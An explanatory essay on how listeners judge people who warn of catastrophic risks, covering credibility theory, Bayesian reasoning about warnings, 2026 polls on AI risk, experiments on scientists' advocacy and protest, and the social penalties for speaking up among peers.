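# Credibility and social cost for people who warn of catastrophic risks

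## Why listeners judge the person who warns

Climate scientists, nuclear physicists, epidemiologists and, more recently, AI researchers have all warned of catastrophic risks, asking others to take seriously a very large disaster that may never happen. Whether they succeed depends partly on their credibility, meaning how listeners judge their competence, integrity and goodwill. Speaking up can also carry a social cost, which is a loss of warmth, closeness, standing, work or safety. Credibility and social cost affect each other. Listeners may believe a speaker more readily after seeing what the speaker lost by giving the warning, and a speaker whom nobody believes is likely to lose more.

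Some catastrophic risks are existential, meaning they could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many are also low-salience. People seldom think about them or rank them among important problems, even if they call them worrying when a pollster asks.

### What sets these warnings apart

Listeners can check most everyday warnings in some way. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking can point to what happened to millions of earlier smokers. When a forecaster predicts a storm, her listeners know by the next morning whether she was right, and after a few hundred forecasts they know roughly how much to rely on her.

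When a catastrophe is rare or unprecedented, there is no reliable past frequency from which to estimate its likelihood, and the person warning of it cannot point to an earlier case. Listeners cannot test the claim either, because the argument may rest on climate models, reactor physics or the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet. Waiting does not help much. Nobody would be left to confirm a warning of extinction, and a danger with a 1% chance of striking each year will leave about nine decades in ten undisturbed, so ten quiet years are little evidence of whether the warning was sound.

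These difficulties vary from one danger to another. Pandemics have happened many times, but a full nuclear war never has. Even so, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, points out that people who saw the nuclear war film *The Day After* in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. An AI takeover has no comparable precedent. The closest comparisons are films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which may help people imagine the danger but also make it look like fiction.

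Trippenbach and colleagues explain the resulting disbelief partly by the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it connects to one's own life. Since AI catastrophe connects to nobody's experience, they argue, accepting it "feels like a leap of faith". They add that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias, and so find scenarios of rapidly accelerating AI unrealistic. The evidence for this account is indirect, because research on the self-reference effect mainly concerns memory rather than belief. Whatever the psychology, someone who cannot check a claim has to decide how far to trust the person making it.

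When listeners can't follow an argument, the speaker's knowledge, track record and motives are real evidence about whether the claim is true, and often the only evidence available to them. Logic textbooks warn against judging an argument by the person who makes it, which is good advice for people who can follow the argument.

### The three parts of credibility

The usual account of what listeners look for goes back to Aristotle, who used the word ethos for a speaker's character as the audience perceives it. Macmillan's *Understanding the Elements of Credibility*, a page from a public-speaking textbook, updates his terms. Practical wisdom becomes competence, meaning knowledge and experience of the subject, and virtue becomes trustworthiness, meaning honesty and fairness. Aristotle also urged speakers to show goodwill by caring more about their listeners' interests than their own.

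The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University began studying credibility experimentally around 1950. They worked mainly with two components, expertise and trustworthiness. Many researchers later dropped a third, goodwill. McCroskey and Teven (1999), in *Source Credibility Measures*, argued that they had done so because of errors in earlier empirical work. They restored goodwill as a separate component and offered a questionnaire to measure it.

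The questionnaire has 18 pairs of opposed adjectives, and respondents place the speaker between the two on a scale from 1 to 7. Six pairs measure competence (such as bright or stupid), six measure trustworthiness, which corresponds to integrity (phony or genuine, unethical or ethical), and six measure caring or goodwill (insensitive or sensitive, not understanding or understanding). Some pairs run from good to bad and others from bad to good, so the scorer reverses some of the answers before adding them up. Each of the three qualities gets a score between 6 and 42.

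Listeners judge a speaker's competence, honesty and goodwill separately, so a speaker can do well on one and badly on another. If an engineer warns that a nuclear plant is unsafe, townspeople may accept that she knows the plant and means what she says, but still think she does not care what happens to them if it closes. Another degree or published paper would not change that, because they don't doubt her competence. A speaker whose listeners suspect exaggeration may instead need to show where he has admitted uncertainty or corrected himself.

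The scale measures how a speaker comes across, not whether the speaker is right, so a confident fraud might score well on all 18 items. A listener also cannot tell from a competence score of, say, 35 how much this person's warning should raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, because working that out requires some probability theory.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, has a simple form when the evidence is a warning:

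**posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)**

The prior odds are what the listener thought before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are what the listener should think afterwards. Odds are another way to write a probability, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The two probabilities on the right describe the speaker: how likely this person was to issue this warning if the danger exists, and how likely if it does not. Only the ratio between them affects how much the listener's odds should change.

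Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, then hears a warning from one of two invented speakers, Anna or Ben. Anna would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Her warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, or about 7%. Ben would warn 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. His warning is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener ends at about 35%.

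Suppose that 100 of 2,000 possible dangers are real. Anna warns about 90 of the real dangers and 1,140 of the others, so about 7% of her warnings are correct. Ben warns about 50 of the real dangers and 95 of the others, so about 34% of his warnings are correct. A listener has much more reason to believe a warning from Ben, even though he misses half of the real dangers and Anna misses only a tenth.

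Anna's silence, however, is stronger evidence of safety than Ben's. A listener who starts at 5% should drop to about 1.3% if Anna says nothing, but only to about 2.7% if Ben says nothing. Anna is not necessarily being careless, because a person who thinks that missing a catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm has good reason to speak up on modest evidence. Her listeners have equally good reason to discount her warnings, and it is hard to blame either side.

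The three parts of credibility fit the ratio fairly well. Competence separates the two probabilities, since a person who cannot tell a real danger from an imaginary one will warn equally often in both cases, making the ratio 1. Integrity and goodwill concern the reasons, other than the danger itself, that a person might have to warn or keep quiet. The next table shows how a listener's estimate changes after learning more about Anna or Ben. All the numbers are invented, and the listener starts at 5% each time.

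| What the listener knows | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who warns readily | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Anna, when warning will probably cost her job | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| Ben, who warns seldom | 50% | 5% | 10 | 35% |
| Ben, with a suspected motive | 60% | 24% | 2.5 | 12% |
| Ben, after three false alarms | 50% | 17% | 2.9 | 13% |

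**Suspicion of motive.** Suppose the listener learns that Ben's institute uses such warnings to raise money, and thinks there is a one in five chance that he would have issued this one whatever the facts. The probability of a warning goes up both when the danger is real and when it isn't, but the second probability, which is smaller, goes up nearly fivefold. The warning therefore loses most of its force, even though the listener still thinks there is a four in five chance that Ben is sincere. Rare warnings are persuasive because they are unlikely without a real danger, so any other explanation for them makes them much less persuasive.

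**Past false alarms.** A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event, whether or not the warning was reasonable. Suppose the listener's 5% false-alarm rate for Ben came from 20 occasions without a danger, on one of which he warned. If he gives false alarms on three more occasions, the rate rises to 4 in 23, or 17%. But a fair count also includes the times when there was no danger and Ben kept quiet, which people tend not to hear about. If there were 40 more of these, the true rate is 4 in 63, and his warning should still raise the listener's estimate of the danger to about 29%. When the danger is unprecedented, Ben's visible record can contain only false alarms, because no real catastrophe has occurred on which he could have shown that he was right.

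**Personal sacrifice.** If Anna expects to lose her job for speaking, she becomes less likely to warn at all, but she should be especially reluctant to warn on weak grounds, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 6. Her warning is then a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. The signal works only if the expected loss deters unconvinced people more than convinced ones. If it had halved both of Anna's probabilities, to 45% and 30%, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5 and her sacrifice would have given the listener no further evidence. Sincere people can also be wrong. Some have given up careers for false beliefs, and if Anna is a poor judge of the evidence, her willingness to lose her job doesn't change that.

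Several warners can raise a listener's estimate of a risk more than one can, provided they reached their views separately. Three independent people like Anna would raise it to about 15%. If all three had read and trusted the same paper, the second and third would add very little. This is one reason a long list of signatures can impress some readers but not others.

A listener's starting probability matters as much as their opinion of the speaker. A listener who begins at 0.1% and thinks as highly of Ben will end at about 1%, while the listener who began at 5% ends at 35%. So someone who remains unconvinced may still trust the person who warned them. They may also have reason to act without being convinced, just as many people insure a house against fires they do not expect. An unprecedented event has no agreed frequency to start from, so people can disagree about the starting probability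 for a long time without making an arithmetic mistake.

Nobody does these sums while listening to a speech, and in real cases the probabilities are guesses. But the formula is useful for working out which facts about a speaker ought to matter, and in which direction.

### Concern and salience

All of this assumes that the listener is paying attention to the danger. Pollsters measure both concern, which is how worried people say they are once an interviewer has named the danger, and salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the problems they think of unprompted. A person can be sincerely worried about an asteroid impact when asked about it and then not think of it again for a year.

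In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where some of the Trippenbach et al. team work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. People using AI to harm humanity worried 52% of adults more, while autonomous AI agents worried 33% more. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even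 if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

Other polls from the same month point the same way, although they asked different questions:

- According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow development down but not to stop it.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.
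- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently on the same poll, gave the share who saw a moderate risk as about two-thirds.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

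Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of Americans concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, not the share who expect AI to end humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably say they are somewhat or even very concerned. The poll also followed a spell of news about rogue AI agents, which may have temporarily raised the figure.

Polls that compare AI with other issues give very different results. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Its *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in August 2026 and again in September, when the polls on human survival were making headlines.

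More people select AI as an important issue when a survey lists it as an option. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported another AP-NORC survey, of 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in that November's congressional elections. But respondents could choose many issues, and 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Gallup's pre-election survey produced a similar ranking, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

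The gap between 1% and 35% comes largely from how the question was asked. An open question requires respondents to think of AI themselves and put it ahead of everything else, whereas a list already includes AI and allows any number of answers. Salience is about what people think of unprompted, so the open question measures it better, though imperfectly. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "unemployment", and Gallup would then count the answer under unemployment.

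Even the people who do name AI may not have catastrophe in mind. EconoTimes noted that in Gallup's October survey 30% of registered voters rated the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, as extremely important to their vote, but that issue is about land, electricity and local consent. The salience of AI as a whole is therefore a generous estimate of the salience of extinction, and even by that estimate AI risk was a low-salience risk in the United States in the autumn of 2026. Most people had become concerned about AI, but it was still nowhere near the top of the list.

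Political professionals also seem to have expected AI to matter less to voters than the cost of living. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 93% of respondents put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues they believed would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 6% included AI and data centres. The results were almost the same for both parties. These are guesses about voters, made before the autumn's polls, but staffers and the members they work for decide which warnings get a hearing.

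When the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions do more to determine policy than any popular mandate, as Trippenbach and colleagues note from earlier work in political science. A scientist who warns about AI may therefore reach millions of people who agree that the danger is worrying but give it little further thought. The judgement of a much smaller group of officials, journalists and fellow experts counts for more because they have the most influence over what happens next, and many of them will already have an opinion of the scientist.

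## Whether scientists lose credibility by taking a side

Scientists who warn of a catastrophe usually have a view about what to do, and many keep it to themselves. They fear that once they argue for a policy, listeners will hear everything they say as part of the argument. The fear has some basis, because people trust a warning less when they suspect a motive behind it, as in the example of Ben.

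The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles for scientists in policy. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions without recommending anything. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and an honest broker sets out the available choices. If asked about an ageing nuclear reactor, an arbiter would estimate the chance of an accident, an honest broker would compare repairing the reactor with closing it, and an advocate might say it should close.

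Pielke favours the honest broker because he thinks advocacy compromises the neutrality that good advice needs. Malik (2026) considers this a false choice between sound science and political responsibility. They disagree partly about what scientists owe society, which no experiment can settle. But whether advocates lose credibility depends on how listeners react, and researchers have tested this repeatedly, mostly with climate scientists.

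### Scientists who recommend a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known of these experiments in 2017. As Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, explains, 1,235 US adults read a short biography of an invented man, Dave Wilson. Some read that he was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts, assigned at random, in which Wilson did one of the following:

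- reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million
- added information about the risks and impacts of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies
- urged action without saying which
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Only Wilson's call for nuclear power lowered his credibility. His call for limits on coal plants was just as specific, so specificity alone cannot explain the loss. Kotcher and colleagues suggested that readers may have suspected him of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power, which just over half of Americans opposed in a 2014 poll.

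The other five posts may still have had small effects. With about 200 readers for each post, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary around their average).

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested the role of controversy more directly. They showed 2,453 US adults a newspaper opinion piece by a Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger. In the other two he also made a proposal, either a mild one to warn the public or a more controversial one to regulate. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

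Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The mild proposals on climate change and severe weather each raised it by about 0.3 points. Calling for regulation to limit climate change made almost no difference, while calling for regulation on severe weather raised his credibility, although readers considered it more controversial than the mild version. Beall, Myers and colleagues later found errors in their data, but confirmed in *Correction* (2019) that all the significant results still held. Taking a controversial position can therefore reduce a scientist's credibility, but it does not always do so.

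In surveys, people asked directly whether scientists should advocate policies generally say yes. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, questioned about 900 members of the public. In the United States, 74% thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies, as did 70% in Germany. Respondents judged a hypothetical scientist who did so to be less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest.

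Support looks weaker in some other surveys. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, cite one in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in public policy debates. The figure was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans.

### The Dutch garden experiment

van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, compared two of Pielke's roles in an ordinary piece of science communication. They started from an article on KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where experts answer the public's questions about climate, on whether it helps to replace garden tiles with plants. From it they wrote two versions by an invented professor of ecology and climate, Ben van Weel.

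In the science arbiter version, van Weel gave the facts, including an estimate that large cities would be about half a degree cooler if every garden were green. In the issue advocate version, he gave the same facts but also told readers to get rid of their tiles, said the government should do more to encourage green gardens, admitted that the precise effect of climate policy is hard to calculate, and mentioned that he had removed all the tiles from his own garden. Half the readers of each version saw a bar chart beside the text and the other half saw a stock photo of a garden.

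In January 2025 the polling firm Ipsos I&O showed the texts to a panel representative of Dutch adults. The team removed six people who had not read the text, leaving 996. Participants rated van Weel on nine statements, three for each part of credibility, using a seven-point scale.

The team had predicted no difference between the roles, but readers rated the advocate slightly higher (p = 0.005). All four combinations of text and picture averaged between 5.1 and 5.3. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but a p-value of 0.005 with about 500 readers per text implies a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations, or a sixth of a point. If one picked a reader of each text at random, the advocate's reader would give the higher rating about 55% of the time. The picture made no detectable difference (p = 0.521), and no two of the four combinations differed significantly.

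Most of the advocate's advantage came from goodwill. Readers rated him clearly more sensitive, somewhat more concerned about society, and slightly more honest and intelligent. They rated him no lower on expertise, competence or trustworthiness.

The cause of the gain is harder to identify, because the advocate's text differed in several ways. It was more personal and informal, and van Weel had done in his own garden what he asked others to do. A neutral professor who wrote informally about his own garden might have gained as much. The advocacy was also mild enough that fewer than 40% of its readers agreed that his personal views had shaped the text.

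Despite the advocate's extra credibility, respondents with gardens who read his text were no more likely overall to feel called to make their gardens greener than those who read the neutral text. People with mostly tiled gardens, the people he needed to reach, responded slightly better to the neutral text, though that difference may be due to chance.

### Scientists who protest

Joining a protest is a more drastic way for a scientist to take a side than recommending a policy. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 US adults a description of a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that led to arrests. In one version, only ordinary citizens took part. In another, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in a third, the scientist joined it.

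The scientist in the experiment was no less credible when joining the protest than when endorsing it, but joining also did not reduce public support for oil and gas drilling, the policy at issue. As Thürmer and colleagues point out, a scientist who endorses a protest has already taken a side. The experiment had no neutral scientist for comparison, so it could not show whether taking a side reduces credibility.

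Thürmer and colleagues had each of their US participants read profiles of two environmental scientists, an activist and a non-activist. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the non-activist wrote for the public and gave interviews. In the second, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas, while the non-activist taught students and organised lectures. The table gives the activist's ratings relative to the non-activist's, in standard deviations.

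| Rating | Rallies and letters | Civil disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Competence or expertise | 0.15 lower | 0.63 lower |
| Honesty or integrity | No clear difference | 0.47 lower |
| Friendliness or benevolence | No clear difference | 0.67 lower |
| Hypocrisy | 0.10 higher | 0.52 higher |
| Credibility of the scientist's findings | Not measured | 0.54 lower |
| Trust in the scientist's field | Not measured | 0.25 lower |
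| Reader's intention to act | Not measured | 0.23 lower |

Ordinary activism reduced the scientist's credibility only slightly, and it did not make readers agree less with what the scientist had written. Civil disobedience reduced credibility much more, and some of the damage spread to the scientist's field. Readers trusted the arrested scientist less but did not dismiss the research. They rated the findings 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for the scientist who was not arrested.

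The design probably made these differences look larger than they would be in ordinary life. Every participant saw both scientists, which invites comparison, and the non-activists were described favorably. In the first experiment, the non-activist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist saw no strong divide between research and activism. In the second, the activist was arrested, while the non-activist openly answered questions from students and colleagues with evidence. Few real scientists have to choose between those two roles.

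The loss of credibility also depends on the audience. In both of Thürmer and colleagues' experiments, people with low trust in science penalised the activist more. In the second, right-leaning participants did too. The Dutch experiment showed a faint version of this pattern. Respondents who cared little about climate change found the advocate less credible than the arbiter, while concerned respondents found him more credible. Thürmer and colleagues also cite a survey from before and after the March for Science, a set of US rallies in 2017. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative.

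An average effect on credibility close to zero can hide a gain among supporters and a loss among the people a scientist most needs to persuade. This may be one reason studies disagree. A review led by Samuel Finnerty, published in June 2026, found no consistent evidence that advocacy by climate scientists strengthens or undermines their credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. The effects it did find were usually modest.

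### Expected roles and personal conduct

Trust in scientists can also depend on whether they do what their audience expects. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) led some participants to believe that climate scientists mainly want to inform the public, and others to believe that they mainly want to persuade it. Participants then read either an informative or a persuasive message. According to Beall and colleagues, participants trusted scientists more when the message matched the expected motive, so persuasion lowered trust among those expecting information but raised it among those expecting persuasion.

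A neutral, informative message lowered trust among people who believed that scientists wanted to persuade them, perhaps because they thought the scientists were hiding their real aim. This is a reason for scientists to say openly when they are moving from evidence to recommendation. An expert who is invited to explain a technology to a parliamentary committee but spends the hour arguing for a ban risks more credibility than one who came as a campaigner.

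Advisers' own behaviour also affects their credibility. Van Sebille and colleagues report that Attari and colleagues (2016) found that climate researchers lost a great deal of credibility when readers learned that the researchers had a large carbon footprint. Readers also became less willing to cut their own energy use. A 2019 follow-up found that communicators with a large footprint reduced support for the policies they advocated.

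It is reasonable for readers to consider a scientist's flights. The flights have no bearing on whether the planet is warming, but they let readers see for themselves whether the person giving the warning behaves as if the danger were real. Van Weel's garden helped him, perhaps for the same reason.

Scientists can lose more credibility by acting against their own message than by taking a side in measured terms. Activists may also face closer scrutiny. Readers in a study by Thürmer and colleagues judged activists more hypocritical, even though the profiles they read described no hypocritical act.

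### How far the results reach

The scientists in the experiments were fictional, so participants had no prior opinion of them and had not heard from their critics. A well-known scientist already has a reputation, and her critics respond within hours. Most participants also read only one or two short texts and rated the scientists immediately afterwards. Van Sebille and colleagues expect a single text to have very little effect after a few weeks. Repeated advocacy by many scientists could have a larger effect, in either direction, but these experiments cannot show which.

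Garden plants and hand-washing signs are also very mild policy topics. Kotcher's participants objected to nuclear power and Beall's to compulsory vaccination, which suggests that studies of mild topics will underestimate how much credibility scientists lose when they call for something many people dislike. Ratings in the Dutch study were already close to the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise, and they showed little of the hostility that a more divisive subject might provoke.

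Most of the speakers also belonged to professions that people generally trust, though that trust is uneven. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how credible they found scientists, from "enthusiasts" to the "estranged". All five groups rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. The Dutch advocate gained most on goodwill, so a scientist who shows concern for the public may be improving a weak rating. But the arrested scientists lost most on benevolence, so whether listeners see advocacy as concern for them depends on the form it takes.

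Credibility also matters only if it helps scientists influence people. When Kotcher first presented his results, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos, a geoscience magazine, that whether a credible scientist's statement shifts people's attitudes is "a different question". The later experiments suggest that it often doesn't. The Dutch readers felt no more called to act, and Americans who read about a protesting scientist supported oil and gas drilling as much as before.

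### AI researchers who call for a halt

None of these experiments involved an AI researcher. The favourable results would carry over to researchers who want AI development halted only if the public reacted to a halt roughly as it did to limits on coal plants. It might not, since most Americans in the CBS News poll wanted a slowdown rather than a stop. A researcher who asks for a slowdown or for safety standards is therefore asking for something popular and probably risks little. One who asks for a complete halt is more like Wilson when he called for nuclear plants, and may lose some credibility even with people who share the worry.

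The public would also have to trust AI researchers about as much as it trusts climate scientists. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they suspected of seeking personal gain. Many AI researchers work for companies whose leaders most Americans distrust. But Beall and colleagues also note that speakers can gain trust by appearing to act against their own interests, as an employee would by calling for their company's work to stop.

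Acting in line with their own advice may be the hardest condition for researchers to meet. A researcher who calls for a halt while training more powerful models resembles the climate scientist with a large carbon footprint. She can reply that resigning would change very little and that she wants a rule that binds every company at once. That is reasonable, but the climate scientist could say the same about giving up flying, and readers still held his footprint against him. Researchers who have left the industry, or never joined it, avoid this problem, although listeners may think they know less about the newest systems.

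The study by Rabinovich and colleagues suggests that researchers who want a halt should say so at the start. Speaking at a rally or signing a public appeal already makes their purpose clear, but if a broadcaster introduces them as neutral experts, they should separate their explanation of the risk from their demand for a halt.

Finally, opinion on the issue would have to stay less divided by party than opinion on climate change. The experiments suggest that if a halt became one party's cause, researchers who called for it would gain credibility with that party's supporters and lose it with its opponents.

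### What scientists fear

Scientists are more cautious than most of these results would justify. Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change engagement of scientists*, surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries, across all fields and career stages. While 58% said they were willing to engage in climate advocacy, only 29% did. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements* covers more confrontational action from the same survey: 47% were willing to join legal protests and 23% had done so, while 45% were willing to engage in civil disobedience and 10% had done so. Scientists who care about climate change were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

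Dablander and colleagues explain the gap with a two-step model. To become willing, scientists must first overcome the fear of losing credibility and doubts about whether advocacy works, whether they know enough, and whether they have anything in common with activists. Some also feel that their own carbon footprint disqualifies them, and Attari's results suggest that this worry is reasonable. Those who are willing then face practical obstacles, such as a lack of time or opportunity, or not knowing any group to join.

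If the model is right, evidence that the public tolerates advocacy would mainly help scientists who are still unwilling to advocate. It would help less with those who are willing but have not acted, because it would not remove barriers such as a lack of time. The two steps, becoming willing and then acting, may overlap, though, since some willing scientists also report fearing for their credibility.

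Scientists consider how their colleagues will react to advocacy, as well as the public. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists, who worried that advocacy could compromise scientific impartiality and invite accusations of biased research or abuse of authority. Kotcher, who spent four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that scientific institutions put a lot of "normative pressure" on their members to avoid anything resembling advocacy. Surveys of the public cannot measure that pressure. Scientists may therefore be too pessimistic about the public's reaction but still be right to expect trouble from colleagues.

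## What speaking up costs among friends and colleagues

Colleagues can punish a person for speaking up without breaking any rule, for example by no longer asking her to lunch or by leaving her out of the next project. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells her team that the system they are building might one day cause a catastrophe. Her teammates have spent years on it, so they may feel accused, or embarrassed that they have no answer. They become a little less friendly towards her. A new recruit who shares her worry notices this and keeps quiet, so the engineer and the recruit each think that almost nobody agrees with them.

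Psychologists have studied these steps separately, mostly with students and mostly on subjects such as meat and climate change. Their results fit together fairly well, though people who keep quiet often seem to fear something other than being disliked.

### Why a warning can sound like an accusation

Meat-eaters may take it personally when a vegetarian at their table orders a meal without meat, even if the vegetarian has not criticised anyone. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, usually about character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying".

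The students also rated people's morality on a scale from -3 to 3. They rated vegetarians 0.32 points higher than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points higher. The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words about them were (a correlation of -0.52). Expecting reproach may have caused the dislike, or students who already disliked vegetarians may have assumed they were smug.

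To find out, Minson and Monin had 255 other meat-eating students rate vegetarians on ten traits. Some first estimated how vegetarians would rate their morality, while the rest did so afterwards. Students who had just imagined being judged rated vegetarians about a third of a standard deviation more negatively. Part of this difference may not reflect dislike, because the traits included "judgmental" and "conceited". Someone who has just thought about vegetarians' harsh opinions could rate them higher on both without liking them any less.

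People who have already taken part in something may react worst to someone who objects to it. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment about a man who was asked to pick a culprit from a line-up of burglary suspects, in which the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. He refused and called the task offensive. Participants who had only observed preferred him to a man who made the accusation, but those who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked him. If AI is similar, strangers will take a warning better than people who have spent years building the systems. The dislike weakened when participants had a chance to affirm their own worth, so a speaker may get a better reception if she acknowledges that her listeners mean well.

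The reasons a speaker gives may also matter. In a conference poster, *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019) reported that participants expected more reproach from a vegan who cited moral principles than from one who cited consequences. They also rated the first vegan lower. By that logic, the engineer would offend her team less if she described what the system might do than if she told them that building it is wrong.

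### Confronting someone about climate change or racism

The vegetarians in these studies had not said anything to anyone. *The Norms Associated with Climate Change* (Steentjes, Kurz and colleagues, 2017) examined what happens when a person openly objects to someone else's remark. The study asked 71 students at the University of Exeter to imagine celebrating in a pub after a group presentation. In one version, a group member named Sam claims not to care about climate change and to damage the environment on purpose. In another, Sam claims not to care about racial equality and to be deliberately rude to immigrants. Another student, Alex, then either confronts Sam, calling it "such a stupid comment", or asks with interest what makes Sam say that.

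When the subject was climate change, participants felt less close to Alex if Alex confronted Sam (4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.24 without a confrontation). They also found Alex less warm (3.18 out of 5, compared with 3.65). When the subject was racism, Alex faced no detectable penalty for confronting Sam. Participants felt slightly closer to Alex after a confrontation, though that difference may be due to chance. Participants disagreed with Sam about equally on both subjects, so sympathy with Sam's view of the climate does not explain the result.

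The confrontation also made Sam's position look slightly more reasonable. Participants' agreement with Sam's remark about the climate rose from 1.20 to 2.47 out of 7 when Alex attacked it, though that is still strong disagreement. These figures are rough because only 37 people read about climate change. The loss of closeness, for example, could plausibly be anywhere between 0.16 and 1.36 points.

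In a follow-up, Steentjes and colleagues gave students the transcript of an invented focus group and varied whether, and how politely, Alex confronted Sam. When the topic was climate change, closeness fell from 4.79 when Alex did not confront Sam to 4.27 when Alex did so politely and 3.81 when Alex interrupted. When the topic was racism, it barely changed. But the "polite" Alex used the same insulting words and only waited for the moderator's question before saying them. Even then, the drop from 4.79 to 4.27 was small enough to be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens to someone who disagrees gently. The reporting is also careless in places. For example, the paper gives 162 participants, but its statistics imply about 178.

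Steentjes and colleagues attribute the difference between racial prejudice and climate change to how moral each issue seems. Participants rated how far they saw the issue in moral terms, such as whether it causes human suffering and whether they could accept other people's opinions on it. Racial prejudice averaged 5.49 out of 7 and climate change 4.24, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in closeness. People put up with rudeness when it defends a rule they regard as moral, but not when it concerns a matter of opinion.

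In the research on vegetarians, by contrast, moral claims caused the resentment. The difference probably depends on whether the listener already agrees with the moral claim. Most British students believe that racism is wrong, so a person who objects to it speaks for them, whereas a vegetarian's principles seem directed against meat-eaters, most of whom don't believe that eating meat is wrong. Another possible explanation is that nearly everyone emits carbon but few people think of themselves as racist, so a listener in the pub may feel that Alex's criticism of Sam's habits applies to them too.

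Warnings about AI probably have more in common with climate change than with racism here. Most people accept disagreement about forecasts, particularly when the harm has not happened yet. A colleague who says that AI carries no serious danger hasn't broken a widely shared moral rule. If somebody calls him stupid, an onlooker may well side with him.

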